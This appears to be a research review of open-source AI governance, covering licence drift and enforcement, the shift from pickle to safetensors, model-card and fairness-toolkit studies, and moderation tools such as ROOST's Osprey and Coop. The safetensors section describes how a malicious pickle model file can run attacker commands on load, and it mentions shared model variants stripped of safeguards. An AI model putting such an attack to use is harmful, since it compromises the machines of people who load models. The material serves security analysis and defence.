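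Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, did much better. In the 2026 follow-up, 39% of the steps from a copyleft model led to a copyleft application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that these licences have had decades of support from software tools that warn developers about conflicts. But some developers may have preferred the GPL for their own code anyway, in which case the match was a coincidence.

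If inattention causes licence conflicts, a tool might help. LicenseRec, a prototype released with the 2025 paper, suggests a licence compatible with everything an application uses. It found at least one such licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Jewitt and colleagues didn't test whether developers would follow the suggestions, and labelling a licence correctly wouldn't make anyone comply with its terms.

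### Whether anyone enforces the restrictions

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposed these licences in preference to ethical guidelines because a court can enforce a licence, while critics dismiss many guidelines as ethics-washing. But it warned that the owner has to detect the violation and then go to court or arbitration. A company with lawyers can do this, but a volunteer collaboration like BigScience would find it much harder and may not even be sure who should sue.

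No court appears to have tested a RAIL. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI companies had suspended some accounts but that no model maker had sought damages or a court order over its terms of use. Developers had plenty of opportunities, because the licences of Stable Diffusion and similar models contain terms that would forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many users made such images anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models, but did so under California's law on unfair business practices rather than a model licence. The 2026 paper by Jewitt and colleagues discusses court cases about pirated books and an ordinary software licence, but none about a RAIL.

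Courts in France, Germany and the United States have upheld ordinary open-source licences, as Pistilli and colleagues describe, so distributing something for free doesn't make its licence unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley think model licences are weak because copyright protects the code that a person writes, but probably not the weights that a training process produces. If nobody owns the weights, the developer may have nothing to license. Contract law might still bind the person who accepted the terms, though not a third party who obtained the model's output without agreeing to them.

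Henderson and Lemley don't think this is entirely bad, because the same terms that forbid harassment often forbid people to build competing models, and broad restrictions can deter honest researchers from testing a system. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. But some laws now rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to put a term in their licences that protects the hidden labels in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. If courts refuse to enforce such licences, that part of the Act could be weak.

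RAILs could still have some effect without a court case. A cautious company may obey a licence that nobody has enforced, and a developer who reads the list of banned uses may notice a risk she had overlooked. Neither effect would show up in a count of licence files.

### Restrictions built into models

A developer can also build a restriction into the model or the software around it, so that it doesn't depend on anyone reading a licence. But people widely share modified versions of open models that lack the original safeguards, such as DavidAU's popular version of Qwen3.8-27B.

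Developers who discover a problem after release have few options. In 2024, Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft had no right to withdraw their permission to use it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue for "modifiable" licences. Under such a licence, a developer could later add a restriction, require everyone to move to a safer version, or end the licence altogether. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to adjust, for example 30 days.

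This would help with users who want to comply but don't know about the problem. It would also make an open model riskier to build on, since a business could lose the right to use it through no fault of its own. Everyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too, and Gagnon and colleagues admit that licence files alone probably wouldn't get it to every user. Judging by the licence-drift figures, very few applications would carry it.

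Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to use contracts or gated access, where people must request a model before they can download it. The developer then at least knows who has the first copy, but gives up some of the openness that attracted users.

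## What changed when safer tools and documents were offered

Adopting a safer file format requires less of developers than adopting an ethical licence, because the format doesn't restrict what anyone does with a model. Hugging Face released one such format, safetensors, in 2022 and built a tool that converts existing models to it. Owners ignored most of the converted copies, yet by 2026 fewer than one in ten popular new repositories contained files in the old, unsafe format. Changes to software defaults probably explain a good part of the shift. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote model cards for other people's models and measured how downloads changed. Few other studies have offered AI developers safer tools or documents and recorded the result, so research on ordinary software is useful too.

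### Files that can run code

For years, most people who shared a model saved its weights in a file using pickle, a module that comes with the Python programming language. Pickle can save almost any Python object, because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. When somebody loads the file, Python carries out the instructions. Most of them only create data such as numbers and lists, but some import a function from elsewhere on the computer and call it.

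An attacker can use a pickle file to run commands on the computer that loads it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one instruction imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, and another calls it with a command the attacker has chosen, which could delete every file on the computer. The command runs while the model is loading, before the user has asked it anything, and the rest of the file can still contain a working model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

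A safetensors file has no place for instructions. It starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name and data type of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the header can't exceed 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

However, a safe weight file can't store the model's architecture, the code that determines how the numbers fit together. A library such as Transformers usually supplies this code, but if a model has an unusual design, the code may come from the model's own repository. A user who agrees to run it is trusting a stranger's program again, and the safe weight file doesn't remove that danger. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) is about this problem.

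### The conversion tool

Hugging Face made it easy to convert models to the safetensors format. Its online tool takes the address of a model saved with PyTorch, makes a converted copy, and opens a pull request to add the copy to the model's repository. The owner only has to accept the request. Anyone can use the tool on any public repository, so the request may come from a stranger.

For *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), Casey, Damian and colleagues searched in August 2024 for repositories that were older than safetensors, had changed during 2024, and held at least one saved model. They found 1,032. Developers had added safetensors files to these repositories in 418 commits (recorded changes), 95.7% of which merged a request from the conversion tool.

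The researchers also collected the tool's requests from across the site, regardless of the project's age or activity. They found about 43,600 requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open.

These results are compatible because one percentage is a share of conversions and the other is a share of requests. Suppose the tool sends one request to each of 1,000 projects. The owners merge 139 of them, and six other owners convert their older models by hand. The tool then accounts for 139 of 145 conversions, or 95.9%, even though only 13.9% of its requests were merged.

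The older repositories do seem to have been more receptive, as around 400 of the 1,032 merged a request. But a merge counts as a change to the repository, so a merge in 2024 could by itself have put a repository in the sample. This may have happened often, because 131 of the conversions took place on 27 March 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues suspect that a new version of the tool was responsible, but found no firm evidence. It seems at least as likely that someone at a large organisation cleared a backlog, in which case the 131 conversions reflect one decision.

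Even owners who converted rarely removed the danger, since 98.7% of the converted repositories kept the old PyTorch file beside the new one. This doesn't matter much to someone with a recent version of Transformers, which loads the safetensors file if both are there, but other software may still open the old file. If an owner updates only one of the files, two people can also download the same model and get different answers. But owners had a good reason to keep the old file, because deleting it would break programs that can't read the new format.

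### Why owners left the requests open

Many of the owners had probably moved on. Hugging Face estimates that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks, and the tool sent requests to models that were months or years old. Casey and colleagues didn't check how many owners were still active on the site, which matters because we can't learn from an abandoned project whether developers want a safer format.

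Some owners had reason to distrust the conversion service. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could hijack the service, which had to open unsafe files to convert them. Casey and colleagues also read the 27 requests that had at least two comments from people. In some of these, commenters reported that the converted model crashed, performed worse or came with the wrong files. In one case, the converted model behaved like the standard model instead of the developer's refined version. Careful owners therefore wanted to test the converted model before accepting it, which takes much longer than accepting it untested.

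Faulty conversions would be a good reason to reject a request, but 27 discussions aren't enough to show why tens of thousands of requests got no answer. Unlike the people who commented, the owners who didn't reply may no longer have been looking after their models.

Knowing the person asking also helped. Of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were merged. Casey and colleagues think this shows that staff trust the tool, but staff could also have had permission to merge their own requests or known the owners. One person made the earliest conversions, six days after the release of safetensors. That person belonged to both organisations involved and had contributed to the format.

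Not everyone converted to safetensors for safety. In one discussion, a developer asked what the point of the format was, and another answered that the files load "much faster into WebUI", a program for running models. Casey and colleagues conclude that developers outside Hugging Face seem less worried about security. A few comments are weak evidence for that, and other developers they studied did compare the safety of safetensors and pickle. Developers who convert for speed get the same protection as those who convert out of caution, but they might switch to an unsafe format if it were faster.

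### Changing the defaults

Requests would never have reached most models. Owners had merged roughly 6,000 of them by August 2024, when Hugging Face hosted almost a million model repositories. But a default in a popular library affects everyone who saves or loads a model with a new enough version.

Hugging Face prepared for the change carefully. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes the plan for Transformers. The developers would check that the format worked, get an outside security audit, install safetensors along with the library, and change the saving format only when enough people had software that could read it. Both Transformers and PyTorch have since changed several defaults:

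| Release | What happens if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Transformers 4.30.0 | The library loads a safetensors file in preference to a PyTorch one |
| Transformers 4.35.0 (around November 2023) | The library saves PyTorch models as safetensors |
| PyTorch 2.6 | The loading function blocks pickle instructions that aren't on an approved list |
| PyTorch 2.11 | The user must confirm before code from an unfamiliar repository runs |

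The 4.35.0 release notes, reproduced in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, described a setting that users could add to go back to the old format. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026), a blog post about repairing LlamaFactory, reports that version 5.0.0 removed that setting. LlamaFactory, a popular program for adapting models, still used it, so its export function crashed. Anyone who wants Transformers to write pickle files now has to stay on an old version.

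For older models, these defaults apparently didn't matter more than the requests. A new default for saving affects an existing model only if someone saves it again. Most of the conversions that didn't involve the tool came after November 2023, which fits the change in Transformers, but there were only about 18 of them.

For new models, the defaults probably mattered much more. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of all repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and at least a fifth of the repositories had no other format. Qin and colleagues used a similar download threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them (929 of 10,023).

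The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% is better seen as a comparison between old and new models than as a measure of one year's progress, because only the first figure includes old models. Such a drop would be expected if defaults change how people save new work but don't affect old files. But new models differ from old ones in other ways. The GGUF format, which is also much safer than pickle, became popular over the same period. Large laboratories may also have chosen safetensors for its speed, regardless of what the library did. Transformers writes its version number into the configuration file it saves with a model, so researchers could test the effect of the new default much better by comparing models saved just before and just after version 4.35.0.

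### When a safe default breaks something

PyTorch took a different approach from Transformers, keeping pickle but restricting which functions a file could call. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that the developers had warned of the change since version 2.4. They knew it would break some existing code.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. People downloaded these repositories almost 80 million times in a month. Many of the models used harmless functions from well-known libraries that weren't on PyTorch's list of allowed functions, so a refusal didn't necessarily mean that a model was malicious.

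Flair, a library for analysing text, makes models of this kind. To keep them working, its maintainers switched off the restriction inside Flair's own loading function. Everyone who loads a model through Flair therefore gets the unsafe behaviour by default, and most of them have no reason to look at the line of code responsible. One maintainer of a library like this can reverse a default for thousands of users, whereas the earlier example of 10,000 projects assumed that each project decides for itself whether to keep it.

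A safe default can also be less safe than it looks. In January 2026, OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed a serious weakness in the restricted loader (*PYSEC-2026-2286*, 2026). A specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code even with the restriction on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. Because everyone depended on the same loader, they could all get the fix by updating, but they were all exposed to the flaw until they did.

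Defaults have also worked against safetensors. A developer on Hugging Face's forum asked why the upload function had converted a model they had saved as safetensors, the safer format, back to PyTorch's older one.

### Unsafe files in 2026

Pickle is now uncommon among new models, but it hasn't disappeared. The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. NVIDIA and IBM also published some. These organisations surely know about the risk, so they may have old software to support or a model that is hard to save in another format.

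Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns visitors about suspicious ones. Among the files that Qin and colleagues found, the site had labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models when the researchers tested it. A developer who keeps seeing harmless files flagged will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

People use models that security companies have warned about. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on where a model came from. Some developers had added the setting that lets a model's repository run its own code on their computers.

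These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. A flagged model isn't always malicious, and the one that appeared most often was Hugging Face's own test model. A model's name in code also doesn't show which file the program opens, and a recent version of Transformers will choose the safe file if there is one. But adapted versions of a model can inherit the unsafe format. Nguyen and colleagues traced one popular flagged model to 24 adapted versions, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

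None of these studies counted the attacks that safetensors prevented. Kellas and colleagues say that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, so fewer pickle files should mean fewer opportunities for attack, but attackers can switch to other methods. Safetensors protects the person who loads a model, but not people who are insulted, misled or impersonated by its output.

In April 2026, Hugging Face transferred control of safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), part of the Linux Foundation. The developers hope to build the format into PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. That could matter a great deal because PyTorch's own saving function, which uses pickle, was still the most common choice among the older repositories in 2024.

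### The model-card experiment

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards attract users. From the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, they chose 42 from 2021 or 2022 that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each, or around 28 hours in total.

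The researchers added 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards alone. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They analysed each batch with a method called difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

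Y is a model's weekly downloads. Treated is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others. After is 1 in the weeks after the change and 0 before it. β₂ is the change in downloads among the comparison models, which reflects anything that affected all models at the time. β₃ is the extra change among the models with new cards, which estimates the cards' effect.

A few models get far more downloads than the rest, so the researchers divided each model's downloads by its own average from before the change. Both groups therefore start at 1. In the first batch, the comparison group rose to 1.024 and the group with new cards rose to 1.022, so β₃ is 0.022 − 0.024 = −0.002, which is practically zero.

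In the second batch, by contrast, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group didn't change significantly. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.01, so a gap that large would be unlikely if the cards had no effect. The 29.0% is the whole change in the treated group (β₂ + β₃). The effect of the cards is that figure minus any change in the comparison group.

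Only one of the two batches showed a benefit from good cards. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people were downloading fewer models. A quiet week might hide some of the benefit, but it can't easily explain the difference between the batches, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three-week period for both.

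The average rise across the two treated groups, weighted by number of models, is about 12%. This is probably a better estimate of a new card's effect than 29.0%, but it is very uncertain because the two groups' results differ so much. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

The experiment also measured popularity, which is a poor substitute for safety. Clear instructions in a card should attract users, but a warning that the model fails on medical questions should deter some of them, which would be a success. If the new cards also filled in the labels that Hugging Face's search uses, more people might have found the models without reading about their limitations.

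The experiment also didn't change what the models' developers did. An outsider wrote the cards, and the paper doesn't report whether the owners kept them up to date or wrote better cards for their next models. A test of safety would have to follow the people who build applications. For example, researchers could add warnings to a random half of a set of models and check whether applications built on those models were more likely to include the recommended filter.

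### Updates, badges and compulsory logins

Ordinary software projects have received automated pull requests for much longer, from tools such as Dependabot that offer to update old dependencies. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects. Those that used automated requests upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with no such tool, although their developers merged only about a third of the requests. Developers said they worried most about updates that might break their software.

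Those projects had chosen to install the tool, so they were probably keener on updates to begin with, which helps explain why they merged more than twice the share of requests that model owners did. Developers merge requests that fix a known security problem even more often. Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, found that developers of JavaScript projects merged about 65% of them, often within a day. A conversion request is easier to put off when the model has never caused trouble.

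Badges, a gentler method, are small images on a project's front page that show, for example, whether its tests pass or its dependencies are current. Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects with dependency badges upgraded 1.4 times as often as projects with no tool. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 repositories of JavaScript packages. Badges that displayed the result of an automatic check were mostly reliable signs of good practice, but the improvements that came with them didn't always last. Neither study proves that badges cause the difference, because maintainers who display them may simply be more careful. Still, a badge showing the result of a safety test on a model's page would be harder to fake than a paragraph in a model card.

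Compulsory rules have produced the largest changes in behaviour. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to take over an account. GitHub had recommended it for years, but in 2022 only about 16.5% of active users had turned it on. During 2023, GitHub gradually made it compulsory for people who contribute code. Nearly 95% of the contributors who were told to enable it that year did so. There was no comparison group, but a gradual change in habits could hardly explain such a large increase.

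Two-factor login doesn't stop every attack. In September 2025, a maintainer of several very popular JavaScript packages received a fake email about his two-factor settings and entered his details on the attacker's website. The attacker then published malicious versions of the packages.

GitHub's rule worked partly because a computer can check whether someone has turned on two-factor login. Hugging Face couldn't similarly enforce a rule that model cards must be honest about limitations. It could detect and refuse new pickle files fairly easily, but that would shut out models from libraries like Flair until the libraries' maintainers found another way to save models.

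## Shared safety tools and what keeps them in use

Most people who offer safety tools can't make them compulsory the way GitHub did with two-factor login, so developers have to want to use them. Somebody also has to keep the tools working after the first release. Fairness toolkits have the longest record, and about two-thirds of them are no longer active. Newer programmes have more money and can name organisations that use their tools, but most of the evidence that the tools help comes from the suppliers.

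### Fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit measures whether a model treats groups of people differently, and many toolkits also try to correct the difference. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are two of the best known. Some corrections adjust the training data, while others change the training process or the model's predictions.

These tools take a lot of learning. AI Fairness 360 alone offers more than 70 measures of fairness, according to Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*. One common measure, equal opportunity, requires that

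TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) = TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

TP is the number of people in a group whom the model rightly approves, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A model approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, and nobody else, so it approves 48 people in the first group and 24 in the second. Equal opportunity holds, because 48/60 and 24/30 are both 0.8. But the model fails demographic parity, another common measure, which requires equal approval rates, because it approves 48% of the first group and 24% of the second. The toolkit can calculate both results, but the developer has to know enough about lending, and perhaps the law, to decide which one matters.

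*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examines how long such projects last. The team searched GitHub using keywords from 14 known toolkits and ended up with about 60 projects (the paper gives 50, 61 and 62 in different places). They then sorted the projects using a statistical model trained on 1,003 other repositories to recognize abandoned projects.

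Only 32.2% of the fairness projects were active, 62.7% were inactive, and the owners of the remaining 5.1% had made them read-only. More than half (53%) had become inactive within their first three years. The researchers looked only at the top ten results for each keyword, which probably favoured popular projects, so the survival rate for all fairness tools could be lower.

Active and inactive projects differed most clearly in their number of contributors. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, and about 195 more merged pull requests. Inactive projects had about 20 more commits from their owners, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Many of these projects may have depended on one person who eventually stopped. But the contributors may not be what kept the active projects going, since people also prefer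 to contribute to projects that are already doing well.

Companies started 43% of the projects, universities 40% and individuals 17%. The company projects had the highest and steadiest activity. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for example, merged 637 pull requests in 2022, which would be hard to manage without paid staff. Demand also mattered. Activity on LangTest and Microsoft's SafeNLP, which test language models, surged in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT made such models popular. Interest can fade even when a project has a famous owner. Google's What-If Tool gained stars quickly at first but fewer in later years.

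Mim and colleagues measured activity in repositories, so their study can't show whether any toolkit led to fairer decisions. A small, finished library may work well for a year without a commit, but it will probably break eventually because the software it depends on keeps changing. Google's ML-fairness-gym, for instance, had to move to a newer version of TensorFlow to stay compatible.

### Osprey at Bluesky

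ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started with software that companies were already using. The non-profit, founded by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, launched in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Its tools are for people who run online platforms, including those where users talk to AI systems or post AI-generated content.

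ROOST's first tool, Osprey, came from Discord. It is a rules engine that checks each event on a platform, such as a new post or a change of display name, against rules written by the platform's staff. If an event matches a rule, Osprey can label the account or take another action. Miller and Ayu explain in *Osprey* that Discord released it because many platforms were building the same kind of tool from scratch. ROOST names Discord, Bluesky and Matrix as users.

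Bluesky, a social network, had its own rules engine, but the engine had no visual interface and its rules were part of the program's code. A safety analyst who spotted a new kind of spam had to ask an engineer to write a rule. With Osprey, analysts can write rules themselves. One rule, about 20 lines long, catches T-shirt spam by looking for new accounts from certain countries that link to a known spam site.

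In a case study of the change, ROOST (2026) reports that Bluesky's staff now write 22 rules a month, up from 13. Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. Early estimates suggest it also saves the safety team about $70,000 a year in data storage.

These figures are much better evidence than stars or downloads because they describe a working system at a named organisation, but none of them measures harm. Bluesky's membership more than doubled in the year before the switch was complete, so its staff might have needed more rules whatever software they used. More rules could also mean more mistakes, and the case study doesn't report how many innocent users Osprey labelled.

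An outside study of Bluesky shows one way to measure the effect. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected posts from March to December 2025 and judged samples of them against Bluesky's policies. They considered 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe, while Bluesky's moderation service had labelled 0.6%. They also picked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, and judged 34.6% of those unsafe.

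This doesn't mean Osprey failed, because the labels came from human moderators and a commercial image classifier, and Bluesky was still using its old rules engine for part of the period. Researchers could find out whether users see less harmful material after a platform adopts Osprey by checking random samples in the same way before and after.

### Coop and who controls ROOST's tools

Coop, ROOST's second tool, is a review console where moderators look at reported posts and decide what to do about them. It began as Cove, a start-up's commercial product. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes how the non-profit bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it, because customers had never been able to run Cove on their own computers. Version 1.0 followed in June 2026. Coop can compare uploads with known child sexual abuse material and send reports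 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives them.

Kyodo, a small messaging platform, set up Coop in a few days. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the system costs $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives, and in its first two weeks it caught 19 child safety threats that Kyodo would otherwise have missed. The period was short and there was no comparison group, but the number of threats detected is closer to a measure of prevented harm than anything in Bluesky's case study.

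Repository statistics would have been far less informative. By September 2026, ROOST (2026) had counted 2,057 unique cloners of Coop's code but only 942 unique visitors to its page. People seldom copy a project without looking at it, so automated systems probably made many of the copies.

ROOST's users have some say in what it builds. Anyone can propose a change, and contributors can use pseudonyms, which matters to people whose work attracts hostility. Bertucio explains in *Open by Design* that a Technical Design Committee steps in when contributors can't agree. ROOST chose the first members and put off deciding how to choose their successors. In *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, Shen lists members from Bluesky, GitHub, the child-safety group Thorn, and two of ROOST's founders, OpenAI and Roblox. Members serve for 18 months, and a platform that dislikes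 their decisions can fork the code.

Shen also mentions repeated requests for an openly licensed classifier that could recognise new abuse images, which don't match any known file. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for such images with a ready-made connection to Coop, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This partly meets those requests. The classifier is free, but organisations must apply to OpenAI and show that they can review and report what it finds. Coop lets a small platform meet that condition without buying anything.

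### gpt-oss-safeguard and its rivals

ROOST also helped OpenAI test and document gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that judge text against a policy the developer supplies. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and quickly revise it without training a new classifier. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the two organisations prepared together, explains how to write such a policy. Anyone may modify the models, but OpenAI decides whether to release an official successor.

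In OpenAI's own test, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Both scores look poor partly because each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it judged every policy correctly. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, and that it takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. For its own products, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the doubtful material to a slower model.

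A competitor's test supports the first point. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier from the AI company Reflection that scores conversations in 14 fixed categories of harm. They compared it with seven other open models using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful items that the model flags. Iris scored 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on AI responses. The other specialised safety models, including both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, scored more than 10 percentage points lower on each. Reflection wrote the policy and built both the benchmark and Iris, so Iris's lead may be smaller elsewhere. Iris also can't take a new policy as input, so the gaming forum can't use it.

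*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a more neutral benchmark of 33 moderation systems, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The best specialised systems detected harmful content about as well as the best general-purpose models, at 93–96%, and specialised systems were typically about five times faster. However, the benchmark left out borderline content, where a carefully written policy should help most.

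Specialised models can also do badly on unfamiliar material. When Majumdar and colleagues tried a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety model, on random Bluesky posts, it got an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on. Giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. A developer therefore needs to test a filter on their own content before relying on it.

Even a good filter creates work for reviewers. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 items a day and 2.7% are harmful, as in the random Bluesky sample. In Reflection's test, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests with its threshold set to flag 5% of safe items. At those rates it would flag about 2,120 harmful items and 4,870 harmless ones a day, so about seven in ten flagged items would be harmless. A platform that installs a filter also needs reviewers and a review tool such as Coop.

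ROOST doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI for models. In October 2026 it added PolicyLM, a much smaller model from the company Musubi that also reads a developer's policy. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced a guide that compares models by accuracy, cost and speed. The guide may be more useful to a small platform than another model.

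### Inspect

Inspect is a free Python framework that helps developers test a model before they use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released it in 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a scorer that grades the answers. Because these parts are separate, a developer can run an existing test on a new model or keep the procedure and change the tasks.

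The institute pays for much of the development, and outsiders contribute ready-made tests to a companion collection called Inspect Evals. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, announced in 2024 that it was adopting the Inspect framework. Such an organisation has an immediate reason to use Inspect, since maintaining its own framework would take time away from running tests.

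Application builders told Gao and colleagues that they needed better tests, and Inspect also seems to meet that need. But a team can run a test, get a bad result and release the model anyway. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether developers who use Inspect fix more problems than those who don't.

### The Apache Responsible AI Initiative

The Apache Software Foundation looks after many projects that AI systems rely on, such as Airflow and Kafka, which manage and move data. In April 2026, it launched a Responsible AI Initiative with $1.5 million from Anthropic and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). The foundation hopes to raise $10 million and plans to run the initiative for at least three years. *Apache Spins Anthropic's $1.5M Into 'Responsible AI' Initiative* (FOSS Force, 2026) points out that the foundation had first presented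 Anthropic's gift as money for its general infrastructure. This change may interest people who are suspicious of sponsors' motives.

The initiative's clearest achievement so far is a three-day round of security scans in August 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 examined 230 of the foundation's repositories for flaws. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the committees in charge of 75 projects first wrote threat models, which explain what each program trusts, what it must protect and which risks it leaves to the people who run it. The foundation's security team checked these documents against the code. Scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI spent less effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions.

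Each finding came with a draft patch. Sensitive findings went privately to the project's committee, which decided whether each flaw was real and when to fix it. The reports listed the most urgent findings first, so volunteers wouldn't spend time on bugs that looked serious but were in code nobody can reach. This is much more considerate than the unsolicited AI reports that many maintainers receive. The foundation says there were few false positives and that repairs are under way, but it hasn't said how many flaws the committees confirmed or fixed, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the software has become.

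Khudairi (2026), in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far*, lists several other tools. One gives Apache projects metered access to language models. Magpie uses AI agents to help maintainers run their repositories, and Sourcelume is meant to record where training data came from. In what appears to be an early draft of the Magpie proposal, potiuk argues that contributors keep arriving but there aren't enough reviewers to keep up, and promises working tools instead of "a position paper". A tool that addresses this shortage should interest the tired maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey, but Khudairi's list doesn't show whether anyone uses these tools.

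Written guidance has taken longer. The Apache Software Foundation appointed a vice president to lead the initiative in July 2026, a month after its board had postponed a plan for a governing committee. In August, the foundation's *Best practices* page still described its advice as an unofficial draft, and in October the initiative was still producing guidelines. The guidelines won't be binding. According to the foundation's *FAQ*, projects govern themselves and adopt what is useful to them.

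### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, has broader aims and fewer results so far. It aims to share open models, tools and techniques for defending software and AI agents. Its members include cloud and security companies, open-source foundations and AI researchers. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, reasonably argues that an agent's safety depends on both the model and the permissions and software around it.

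In September 2026, the only specific work on that page was a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn anyone affected and turn recurring failures into recommended safeguards. The Alliance had published the proposal for comment, and the service didn't yet exist.

The exchange could be a good plan, because developers currently learn little from failures that other companies keep quiet about. But it depends on companies reporting embarrassing incidents, and an invitation to comment doesn't test whether they will. The number of reports it receives in its first year and the number of projects that adopt a safeguard as a result would be better measures of its success than the number of members.

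### What the tools in use have in common

The programmes differ in who pays, who decides and how much evidence they have produced.

| Programme | Main source of money | Who decides on changes | Best evidence beyond downloads and stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkits | Companies and universities | Each project's owner | About a third of projects are active |
| Osprey and Coop | Technology companies, through ROOST | Contributors, then a committee | Bluesky's rule-writing; 19 threats caught at Kyodo |
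| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | OpenAI, though anyone can adapt it | Accuracy tests, with mixed results |
| Inspect | UK government | The institute, with outside contributors | Adoption by other testing organisations |
| Apache initiative | Anthropic and Alpha-Omega | Each project, for its own code | Scans of 230 repositories |
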